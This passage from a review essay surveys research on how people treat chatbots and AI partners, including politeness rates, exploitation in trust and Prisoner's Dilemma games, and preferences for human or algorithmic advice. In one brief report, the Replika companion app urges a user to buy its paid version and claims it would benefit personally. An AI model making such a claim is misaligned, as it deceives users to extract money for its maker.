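Relationship goals are almost absent from these answers, yet the students in the desert experiment still made a few friendly remarks to the program. People may make such remarks without intending to. If so, they would not mention them in an interview. The method may also have exaggerated the contrast, because someone who has just described friendship and must then apply the same words to Siri will naturally think of differences. The voice assistants of 2019 also mostly answered one question at a time, so the interviewees had little experience of a machine that could sustain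 a conversation.

### Writing to a human agent or a chatbot

Clark and colleagues suggest that talking to a conversational agent is like talking to someone at a front desk. Customer service therefore allows a fairer comparison of people and machines than friendship does, and many companies now use both to serve customers. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025), who both work at Amazon, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on large language models. They had a language model score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as politeness and clarity.

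Customers' messages to humans scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and formality than messages to the chatbot, 5.3 per cent higher for grammar and 1.4 per cent higher for variety of vocabulary. Clarity, emotional intensity and amount of useful information did not differ significantly. Customers gave the chatbot the information it needed to solve the problem but worded it less carefully, as one would expect if they had the same goals but cared less about the impression they made.

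The study has real conversations on both sides, which the desert experiment lacked, but Zhang and Yu did not randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot. Customers with different problems or habits may have ended up with different partners. Zhang and Yu also published only relative differences. On a five-point scale, a 14.5 per cent difference could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6 of a point.

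Another study, which Zhang and Yu describe, comes closer to isolating the effect of the belief. It compared customers who knew that a human was involved with those who did not, in chats where humans and software shared the work. The customers who knew wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared how they came across.

The difference in politeness looks modest beside the desert experiment, where people made more than three times as many relationship statements per word to a human as to a machine. The two measures are not equivalent, but the setting may also matter. Customers do not usually tease a human agent or talk about their diet, so they have less social talk to drop when the agent is a machine.

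General chat logs are much harder to compare. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) analysed 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. The human pairs were equals who had received reading material to chat about, while the ChatGPT users were mostly asking for something. A difference in average politeness between the collections might therefore come from the situation rather than the partner, so Mitiaeva and Xiao compared the two speakers within each conversation.

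They also measured how closely each message resembled the previous one in vocabulary, style and emotional tone, since people who get on tend to adopt each other's ways of speaking. Between humans, replies tended to resemble a message more closely when it contained hedges or other softening. When ChatGPT softened its language, the user's next message tended to resemble it less. This may be because users are indifferent to a machine's tact, or because chatbots hedge and apologise most when they have failed or refused, and the user then has to change direction. The logs are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

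### Expecting the chatbot to understand

People still try to make themselves understood when they talk to a chatbot. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on the Claude website from April and May 2026. Something slowed the user down in about half of them, often a vague request that the model misread. In 78.7 per cent of these cases the user tried to fix the problem, for instance by supplying missing material or correcting the model.

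Users also now leave more for the chatbot to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to make public. Among requests for the chatbot to do something, the share that named the action, as in "translate this to English", fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent. More users typed fragments such as "to English" or pasted in a text with no instruction. This looks like the shorthand people use with a colleague who knows what they are working on, although part of the change comes from longer conversations, where earlier messages make the request obvious.

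People can expect too much of the machine's understanding. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, who had found that people who know a remark is sarcastic tend to assume the listener will notice, even when the listener lacks the information needed to tell. In the new version, 327 students in German-speaking countries watched recordings of students using ChatGPT's voice function.

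In one recording, a student called Hannah asks a chatbot whether the cafeteria is still open, and it says yes. She goes there and later tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." She has found food in one version and locked doors in the other. The voice is neutral in both, and the chatbot has no information about what happened.

Across six such stories, participants thought the speaker was sarcastic 82 per cent of the time when things had gone wrong and 2 per cent when they had gone well. They thought the chatbot had taken the remark as sarcastic 36 per cent of the time when things had gone wrong and 1 per cent when they had gone well. They expected it to reply as if it had understood the sarcasm, for example by apologising, 18 per cent of the time when things had gone wrong and 4 per cent when they had gone well.

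Petrasch and Jucks take this as evidence that people treat a chatbot socially, since nobody would expect an inanimate object to notice sarcasm. But a chatbot does process language, and current models often recognise sarcasm when the context reveals it. The participants forgot what the chatbot could not know, an error people make whenever they judge a situation from their own point of view. The experiment had no group that judged a human listener, so it cannot show whether people make more or less allowance for a machine's ignorance than for a person's.

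### A humanlike partner that watches

In the desert experiment, people mostly ignored a program's bluntness. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) made a machine's behaviour harder to ignore in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*. They had 48 adults write a short opinion piece in an online editor, with help from an AI based on GPT-4o. In the most tool-like version, the AI made suggestions only when the writer pressed a button. In another, suggestions appeared while the person was writing. In the most humanlike version, the AI also had its own cursor, which moved around the text and typed suggestions one character at a time.

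Each person wrote the main piece with one version and then tried the other two. When the AI behaved like a human, some writers felt it was monitoring or judging them. One typed faster because the AI's cursor seemed to be chasing theirs, and others stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do. They knew it was software, but still felt some of the pressure of having a person watch them write.

Participants felt less obligation to the AI. One found it easier to ignore than a human collaborator "because there was nobody else's emotion to consider". In a pilot study, by contrast, eight researchers playing the editor mostly avoided changing the writer's text directly, partly out of politeness. People can apparently feel self-conscious with a machine without being considerate toward it, although both belong to the relationship side of a conversation.

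When asked whether such an AI should be humanlike, participants generally said that they wanted a tool, and that a tool did not need to seem human. Their questionnaire answers were less clear. On a scale that rates a system as a conversation partner, the button version averaged 76.3, the version with the cursor 77.4, and the version that interrupted without showing a cursor 64.7. Some writers said the cursor helped because it showed them what the AI was working on. Only 16 people rated each version, so these scores are exploratory, but they suggest that unexplained interruptions bothered people at least as much as humanlike behaviour did.

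### How often users say please

The students in these experiments knew that a researcher was studying them, whereas logs show how people write when they simply want help. In the public ChatGPT conversations that Šekrst and Karlić sampled, 16.2 per cent of requests and questions contained a politeness marker or similar social touch in 2023, and 10.9 per cent in 2025. Purely social messages, such as greetings and thanks, were rare in both years, at 2.3 and 1.6 per cent. With nearly 1,000 prompts from each year, chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent, so people may be becoming less polite. But many more people used ChatGPT in 2025, and the newcomers may have been less polite from the start while the original users kept their habits. The conversations people share may also differ from those they keep private.

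According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people who use an assistant for a task mostly write in a neutral tone, with few polite messages and hardly any rude ones. Language models that simulate users are far more polite, so a company that tests its assistant on simulated users will overestimate how polite its customers are.

People say they are much more polite than this. In YouGov's 2025 survey of AI users in 17 countries, 43 per cent said they regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI, 18 per cent said they always do and 17 per cent never, KnowTechie reports. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT* puts polite users at 67 per cent in the US and 71 per cent in the UK. In a 2026 Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers, commissioned by the company TripleTen, 86 per cent said they use both expressions with AI, and 27 per cent said they do so every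 time.

Surveys count people, while Šekrst and Karlić counted messages, which explains part of the difference. Someone who says "please" in one message out of twenty can truthfully claim to use the word. It is harder to explain the answers of people who say they are always polite. If 18 per cent of users were polite in every message, and all users sent the same number, at least 18 per cent of messages would contain some courtesy, but only 10.9 per cent of the requests and questions from 2025 did. Some of these people may mean that they say "please" once in each conversation. People who share their conversations may also differ from those surveyed, and curt users may send more messages. Some people probably also remember being more polite than they were.

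### Habit, norm or technique

People give three main reasons for being polite to a chatbot, and each implies different behavior. If politeness is a habit carried over from other conversations, it should weaken as people get used to machines. If people believe courtesy is right, perhaps because rudeness would be bad for their own character, their politeness should persist even when it feels unnatural. If they are polite to get better answers, their politeness should appear when they ask and stop once they have the answer.

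Many users believe that politeness gets better answers from AI. One office worker in the Talker Research poll thought that AI was more likely to respond correctly to a prompt, even a poor one, if it included "please". The evidence is mixed. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five language models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11 per cent, but the effect varied with the model, the language and the earlier conversation. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

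Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reports the opposite from a Penn State study, in which GPT-4o answered 50 multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts became ruder. But Mehta and colleagues scored qualities such as clarity and depth, while the Penn State study counted correct answers. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. Users have little reason to expect that saying "please" will reliably help, though people can still be polite because they mistakenly believe it will.

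Courtesy at the end of a conversation is hard to explain as a way to get better answers, because the user already has the answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, puts thanks in a separate category, with examples such as "Thank you and have a great day!", and notes that they often close a successful exchange. Users of chatbots designed for company or casual talk also say goodbye, though they don't need to in order to end the chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports farewells in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot and 11.5 per cent of 20,810 with an app called Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest did.

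Habit and norm are harder to tell apart, because both lead people to be polite when it gains them nothing. In the Talker Research poll, 64 per cent of office workers said it was important to show AI common courtesy, so many people at least endorse the norm. But a norm about one's own character should apply to any partner and not wear off during a conversation. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 people, in which politeness declined over a session, and faster with an AI than with a human. That fits a habit that weakens when nothing sustains it. A humanlike avatar slowed the decline, so courtesy also depended on how human the machine seemed, which neither self-respect nor a belief in better answers would explain.

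## Whether people extend fairness and obligation to machines

Saying "please" to a chatbot takes almost no effort. If people treat a machine as a social actor, they should also be willing to give something up to be fair to it, and feel bad when they cheat it, because people can wrong a social actor but not a tool. The Stanford participants who repaid a helpful computer with extra colour comparisons spent less than a minute on them. Economists use a harder test, in which people play for real money and earn less if they are fair to a partner.

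### A round of the trust game

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used a trust game between an opener and a responder. The opener can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the responder, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the opener. Each point is worth two cents, and each pair plays once, without talking.

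If the opener passes, a fair responder leaves both players with $1.40, while a selfish one takes $2.00 and leaves the opener with nothing. The opener could have had a safe 60 cents by not passing. Being fair costs the responder 60 cents and brings no later reward, because the two never play again.

An opener who passes earns 70 points if the responder is fair and nothing otherwise, so passing beats the safe 30 points on average only if the chance of a fair responder is above about 43 per cent. An opener who expects fairness can therefore pass for entirely selfish reasons. Only the responder's choice shows whether a player feels any obligation to the other.

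### Expecting cooperation and returning it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to betray them, or because they expect it to cooperate and are happy to take advantage. Karpus and colleagues tested these explanations separately by asking players to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. They told some players that their partner was another person and others that it was an AI "being developed to reason similarly to humans". The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, so the partners differed only in how they were described.

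In the trust game, which 403 people played, 79 per cent of responders with a human partner expected the partner to cooperate, as did 83 per cent of those with an AI partner. But when the partner cooperated, 75 per cent were fair to the human and only 34 per cent to the AI. At those rates, a human who moved first earned about 53 points on average by cooperating, and an AI about 24, less than the 30 points guaranteed for not cooperating. Karpus and colleagues warn that AI systems that learn from such treatment may become less cooperative.

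The same pattern appeared in two games where partners choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 70 points each and two defectors earn 30 each, but a lone defector earns 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Chicken is similar, except that a lone cooperator still gets 20 points and two defectors get none.

| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
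|---|---|---|
| Trust game, opener | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust game, responder | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

Among Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with an AI, so mistrust alone does not explain the gap.

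The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply want to beat a machine. Two cooperators earn 100 points each, while a defector gets a safe 50 and leaves a cooperative partner with nothing. Defecting against a cooperative AI would therefore put a player ahead of it, but earn the player less than cooperating. Players cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human, and the difference was not significant. They took advantage of the machine when doing so earned them more, but didn't give up points just to beat it.

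In the trust game, the responder may not see the opener's move as a kindness, since the opener hoped to gain from it. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a longer game in which the partner takes a risk for the player's benefit with no chance of extra profit. The player can then split the winnings, for a dollar each, or take two dollars and leave the partner with nothing. Of the 49 players with a human partner, 43 per cent split the money, compared with 22 per cent of the 51 with an AI partner.

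Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this as a difference in obligation, since people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. This expectation also extends to language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants each picked a number, and whoever came closest to a set fraction of the average won. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose zero more often against language models than against other people, and when the researchers asked 11 of them why, six cited the models' reasoning and four said they expected the models to cooperate.

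### Guilt and blame

*People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) used three other standard games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. In the public goods game, players pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. In all three games, people shared less with machines than with humans and felt less guilty about exploiting them, according to *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experimental studies.

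Karpus and colleagues also found that players who had exploited a kind AI reported less guilt than those who had exploited a kind human. This comparison probably understates the difference. Most players who would feel very guilty about cheating a person don't do it, so those who cheated the human were probably unusually insensitive to guilt.

Chugunova and Sele find that people have weaker feelings, both positive and negative, toward machines than toward other people. In one experiment they review, participants thought coercion by a computer was less unjust than coercion by a person, and retaliated less. People who feel they owe a machine little also seem to blame it little, perhaps because they don't think it meant any harm. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Stanford participants who did careless work for an unhelpful computer.

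In another experiment in the review, participants could earn more by misreporting a coin toss, and they lied more often when they reported to a computer than to a person. The money presumably came from the researchers in either case, so the computer seems to have made it easier for them to cheat other people.

In other experiments, people showed more concern for machines. Chugunova and Sele describe people who became stressed when researchers asked them to give a robot "painful" electric shocks, and people who would not knock down a tower a robot had built if the robot protested and started "sobbing". The AI partners in the trust game gave no sign of distress. People may feel more obligation to a machine that appears to suffer than to an anonymous player in a money game. But they can be reluctant to watch something that looks like pain without believing that they owe the machine a fair share.

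### Japan and the United States

Most of these studies recruited participants in Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the 2021 study.

Japanese responders in the trust game were fair to 66 per cent of humans and 56 per cent of AI partners, compared with 75 and 34 per cent in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation in Japan was almost the same with human and AI partners, at 41 and 42 per cent. The Japanese responders were kinder to the AI than the Americans were, although fewer of them expected it to cooperate (70 per cent against 83 per cent).

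On a scale from 0 to 6, players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may keep people in Japan from exploiting AI, since earlier research found people there more willing to believe that robots can have emotions. They did not test this explanation, and guilt that people report after a choice cannot show what caused the choice.

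The paper's abstract says that exploitation of cooperative machines "is absent in Japan", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Across both games, among players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 per cent cooperated with humans and 61 per cent with AI. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, so the results support a smaller gap in Japan but not the absence of one. An earlier experiment, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), found that participants from both countries thought of machines as "them" and cooperated less with machines than with humans.

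De Melo and Terada shrank the gap in both countries by giving the machine a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity. Participants also cooperated with a machine from another culture as much as with a human if it expressed joy after both sides had cooperated, but not if it expressed joy after exploiting them. De Melo, Gratch and Krueger (2021) found that the difference between people's generosity to humans and to machines was much smaller among participants whom COVID-19 had affected badly.

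### Who gets the machine's money

The low cooperation rates in all these games may show only that people know a machine has no use for money. A human partner who loses 70 points goes home with $1.40 less, but if nobody receives the machine's earnings, a responder who takes the 100 points has cheated nobody.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 had not told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Only nine passed the money to a person. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between an option that favoured themselves and one that favoured their partner, either in a dictator game or as the responder in a game like the trust game. The partner was another participant or a machine, and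 the researchers varied what they told participants about the machine's earnings.

People chose the generous option 30 per cent of the time with a human partner. With a machine, they did so 24 per cent of the time if the money went to another participant or to the programmer, 13 per cent if the machine kept it, and 9 per cent if nobody received it. Giving the machine's earnings to a human closed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gap between human and machine partners. A gap of about six percentage points remained even though a person lost out in both cases, so people seem to care less about that person when a machine is in between.

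When nobody benefited, people stopped repaying the machine's kind moves and no longer minded being ahead of it. Only 3 to 5 per cent of their choices were generous ones that did not increase the total payout, and von Schenk and colleagues attribute these to confusion or a wish to impress the researchers. The experiment is good evidence that people feel obliged to the people behind a machine, but it gives almost no sign that they feel obliged to the machine itself.

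Participants who were not told what happened to the money were about as selfish as those who knew that the machine kept it. After playing, 42 per cent of them said they thought nobody received it, compared with 18 per cent of a separate group who read the same instructions but did not play. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believe this partly because it makes selfishness easier to justify.

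Karpus and colleagues had tried to meet the objection in 2021 by telling some new participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. Responders in the trust game still exploited it. But an institution is a vague beneficiary, and the researchers accept that it is not the same as a particular person. In the comparison with Japan, the machine's points benefited nobody, and participants were not told otherwise. The Japanese result is more surprising for this reason, since many people there gave up money for a partner that could not use it. Some of them may have imagined a human beneficiary, as Karpus and colleagues also note.

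Outside the laboratory, a company usually profits from a chatbot. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their paid versions. Replika, a companion app, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT made no recommendation and replied that the payment would not benefit it. A user who believes Replika may feel obliged to it, though the money goes to its maker.

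### Games against language models

In most of the older games, the machine made a choice without communicating. Language models can bargain, promise and explain, and talking is one of the most reliable ways to get people to cooperate with each other. People cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". Two experiments from 2026 tested whether conversation removes it.

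Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round and a short exchange of messages before each choice. In the main part of the experiment, the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The researchers instructed the machines, which ran on GPT-4, to be selfish, to be cooperative, or to value fairness while slightly favouring themselves.

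Students cooperated with the fair machines about as often as with humans. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, but with 144 people in each group, the data are also consistent with students cooperating up to about a third of a standard deviation less with the machines. They cooperated much less with the selfish machines than with humans. They also cooperated half a standard deviation less with the cooperative machines, even though those machines almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Like the American responders, the students exploited reliable kindness.

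Wang and colleagues think the fair machines succeeded because, like people, they cooperated on condition that others did too, and occasionally broke a promise when they detected a risk of losing out. But the machines also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not show that breaking promises helped. The students also broke promises more often to the fair machines than to humans.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played repeated games with a single partner, which was GPT-5.2 or, in one group, another person. People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not talk to it, 84 per cent when they could chat before each game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. The last figure was about eight points higher than between two people under the same rules, but this eight-point gap was only borderline statistically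 significant and shrank in later games.

Much of this cooperation may be self-interest, since even a player who felt no obligation had good reason to cooperate. Two cooperators earned 30 points each per round, two defectors 17 each, and a lone defector 37. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, cooperating throughout with a cooperative partner earns 150 points, while defecting from the start against a partner that never forgives earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, and it punished defection for longer than people did.

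Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people followed when they could talk before every round. Tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, was the most common against a human. Unconditional cooperation was the most common against the AI, with an estimated 40 per cent of players following it, compared with 15 per cent against a human. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies produce the same moves while both sides cooperate. No human pairs played without talking, so it is unclear whether conversation removed a penalty or repeated play had already done so.

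An older experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe suggests that repetition alone is not enough. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers separately varied whether the partner was a bot and whether participants believed it was one. Participants cooperated more with bots than with people, but not when they knew the partner was a bot. The 2026 results therefore need not mean that people now feel more obliged to machines. Language models may instead be better at convincing people that cooperation is likely to benefit them.

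### Insulting an assistant

Unlike someone who exploits a machine for money, a person who insults one gains nothing except perhaps amusement. In 2017 journalists found that assistants such as Siri and Alexa answered insults and sexual remarks coyly, and companies later made the replies firmer. Nobody outside the companies knows how often users insult these assistants, because the companies do not release the conversations (Lima and Morisseau, 2025, *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*). In many published studies, researchers wrote the insults themselves and recorded the assistant's answers, or asked people to judge such exchanges.

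Most of the evidence from real conversations concerns an older chatbot called Jabberwacky. Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam found that users' insults to it differed from the curses people direct at a tool that won't work, and were more frequent and aggressive than insults in conversations between people. They concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the chatbot as something between an object and a person. This fits the economic games, in which people recognised the machine as a partner but felt little need to spare it. Some of the insults may have been play. Lima and Morisseau note that many free add-ons for Alexa exist only to make it tease or insult its owner.

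Lima and Morisseau find little evidence that people who abuse machines become more abusive to other people. In one study they cite, people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their ordinary tweets, but the researchers attributed this to antisocial tendencies they already had. The correlation cannot rule out that abusing machines makes people more abusive to others. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record how they treat both people and assistants.

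## Which tasks and manners people want from a machine

People who feel little obligation to a machine may still be glad of its help with some tasks. A traveller might let software choose the quickest route to a funeral but not the readings. The best-known experiments on such preferences are older than today's chatbots. They concern which tasks people want done by "algorithms", programs that rank, score or recommend without holding a conversation. They don't cover how a program should talk, but what people think a machine is good for also affects what they expect when they talk to it. Someone who believes that a program can only calculate will use it for transactions and take anything personal to another person.

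### Mechanical and human decisions

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports a September 2016 experiment in which 228 Americans each read about a decision at work, attributed to either a manager or an algorithm.

Two of the decisions seemed to need mechanical skill: telling a factory worker which machine part to check, and calling in a café worker because the shop expected more customers. The other two seemed to need human skill: choosing job applicants for interview, and evaluating a call-centre worker from the content and tone of past calls. Lee had tested this division on 21 other people, who expected algorithms to be slightly better at the factory and café decisions and managers to be better at hiring and evaluation.

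Participants rated how fair the decision was and how far they trusted the decision-maker, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Fairness (manager / algorithm) | Trust (manager / algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory assignment | 6.21 / 5.90 | 5.33 / 5.52 |
| Café shift | 3.96 / 3.61 | 3.66 / 3.29 |
| Hiring | 5.78 / 4.20 | 5.37 / 3.55 |
| Performance evaluation | 6.11 / 3.39 | 5.00 / 2.48 |

The published statistics imply a gap in fairness of about 1.2 standard deviations for hiring and 2.4 for evaluation, both very large effects. The differences for the factory and the café were not significant. This does not show that people were indifferent, because most groups had fewer than 30 people and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

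Lee had predicted that people would think algorithms fairer at hiring and evaluation, because those decisions leave the most room for a manager's bias. Participants did see algorithms as impartial. One wrote of the factory program, "It has no bias." But in hiring, they objected that a program would search for key phrases and miss qualities that nobody can measure, such as a good personality. A rule that treats all applicants alike can still seem unfair if it ignores what makes one of them right for the job. The machine heuristic therefore does not always favour the machine, even when people accept that machines are unbiased.

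Participants judged someone else's situation from a few sentences. Lee also points out that such algorithms often do not interact with the people they manage. A worker who could ask a chatbot why it gave them a low score might see the decision differently.

### Objective tasks and practical goods

Lee's experiment cannot show which of the many differences between factory maintenance and hiring matters. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed that people rely on algorithms more for objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than for subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. They ran six experiments with more than 56,000 participants in all. One used online advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. About 2 per cent of people clicked on the advertisement for dating advice from a human, and 0.5 per cent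 on the one for dating advice from an algorithm. The rates for financial advice were almost equal.

Clicks are real behaviour, unlike Lee's ratings, but clicking does not commit anyone to anything. Dating and finance also differ in ways other than objectivity, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. When the researchers described matchmaking as benefiting from numbers, people were more willing to use an algorithm for it.

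People may also rely more on a machine when a task is hard. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes a 2021 experiment in which 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs, with suggestions from an algorithm or from other people. The larger the crowd, the more they followed the algorithm, and this tendency was stronger than the tendency to follow other people. Aaron Schecter, one of the researchers, says that laypeople expect computers to be good at counting. Difficulty may therefore make people rely more on a machine only for tasks they already think it can do well, and someone struggling to write a wedding speech might ask a friend instead.

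Shoppers make a similar distinction between practical and pleasurable products. Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, report that people in studies with more than 3,000 participants tended to believe that AI gives better advice than humans about function and worse advice about pleasure. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Cian teaches, one study asked people to choose between a property picked by an estate agent and one picked by the agent's algorithm. People thinking in practical terms chose the algorithm's property 60 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those thinking about how much fun it would be to live there.

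Participants ate one of two identical chocolate cakes, supposedly made with ingredients that either an AI or a human chocolatier had chosen. They rated the AI's cake as healthier and less tasty.

In another of these studies, people who wanted advice matched to their own unique preferences favoured a human, whether they cared about function or pleasure. So objectivity is not the only thing that matters. For example, a person choosing running shoes for an unusual foot has a practical aim, but may not trust a program to detect what is unusual about it.

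Longoni and Cian also found that the preference for a human alone disappeared when an AI narrowed down a range of chocolate bars and a human chocolatier made the final choice.

### Newer tests of the same preferences

All these experiments predate ChatGPT. Participants who read "an algorithm" probably pictured a spreadsheet or a film recommendation. Newer studies give some idea of what has changed.

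*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 163 studies with 82,078 participants and argues that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the task to be personal. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people preferred AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. They avoided it for diagnosing skin cancer, although AI does that at least as well as doctors, because they wanted personal attention. MIT Sloan also points out that a recruiter may see sorting résumés as an impersonal chore, while the applicants see it as very personal. Whether a task seems personal must therefore depend partly on the person's role in it.

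Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how personal the task was. Those ratings were not experimental conditions, so the tasks may also have differed in other ways. The analysis probably includes the older experiments, in which case it organises their results more than it confirms them.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded to AI slightly negatively, by 0.21 standard deviations. This dislike was smaller in more realistic studies and had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years, particularly when people judged the AI's competence.

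The two analyses disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* finds that people's preference for AI is stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues find that robots draw the most negative responses of any kind of AI. "Robot" may mean a machine arm in one study and an almost human face in another. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, which explains Zehnle and colleagues' work, attributes some of the dislike to the discomfort people feel when a machine looks nearly human but not quite.

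Individual experiments from 2025 suggest that the old division has weakened but not disappeared. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions* (2025) reports three experiments comparing AI with a human expert. AI had the advantage for products whose qualities a buyer can check in advance, but neither had an advantage for products that people must try for themselves. The older results would have led one to expect an advantage for the human expert there.

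But people may judge a machine's advice favorably and still not take it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who only evaluated it rated human and AI advice about equally, while those who had to decide preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little to do with them. Antoniou's participants only evaluated answers, so their even-handedness does not show that they would have acted on an algorithm's advice.

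Some of the apparent change since 2016 could therefore come from studies that ask people to evaluate AI's work rather than rely on it. Repeating Lee's hiring scenario word for word with today's participants would be a fairer test of whether attitudes have changed.

### When the stakes are high

Castelo and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms for consequential tasks. Esade reports that people respond most negatively to AI in transport, law and social welfare, and least negatively to AI in business operations and management. These findings compare different tasks, so a reluctance to let AI decide a welfare claim may come from the stakes or from wanting a person to hear the case.

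When an important decision goes badly, people's expectations of machines can lead them to judge a machine more harshly than a human. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, had 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI Robot". On a five-point scale, participants rated the human decision 2.72 for fairness and the AI's 2.28, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

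Jones-Jang and Park found two beliefs that affected these ratings in opposite ways. People who thought the AI had performed inconsistently judged it more harshly, which the researchers attribute to people expecting machines to do the same thing correctly every time. But people also thought the AI had less control over the outcome than a human would, and this made them more lenient. One mistake may therefore lower people's opinion of a machine they expect to be exact more than it would lower their opinion of a person, even if they blame the machine less.

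The surgery scenario was slightly uneven because it gave the human surgeon long experience and a Harvard degree but gave the robot no credentials. The lawsuit scenario did not have this problem and produced similar ratings. Neither scenario had a low-stakes version, so the experiment shows how people react to a serious failure but not whether they would react less strongly to a trivial one.

### Sympathy from a machine

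A chatbot's comforting words tend to impress people, even though comforting someone seems far from a mechanical task. People are less impressed when they know a chatbot wrote the words.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports an experiment that separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who participants thought wrote it. Participants rated replies that ChatGPT or physicians had written for an online forum, some labelled truthfully and others falsely. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies whichever label they carried. They also gave higher ratings to replies they thought a physician had written, so ChatGPT's replies were rated highest when labelled as a physician's.

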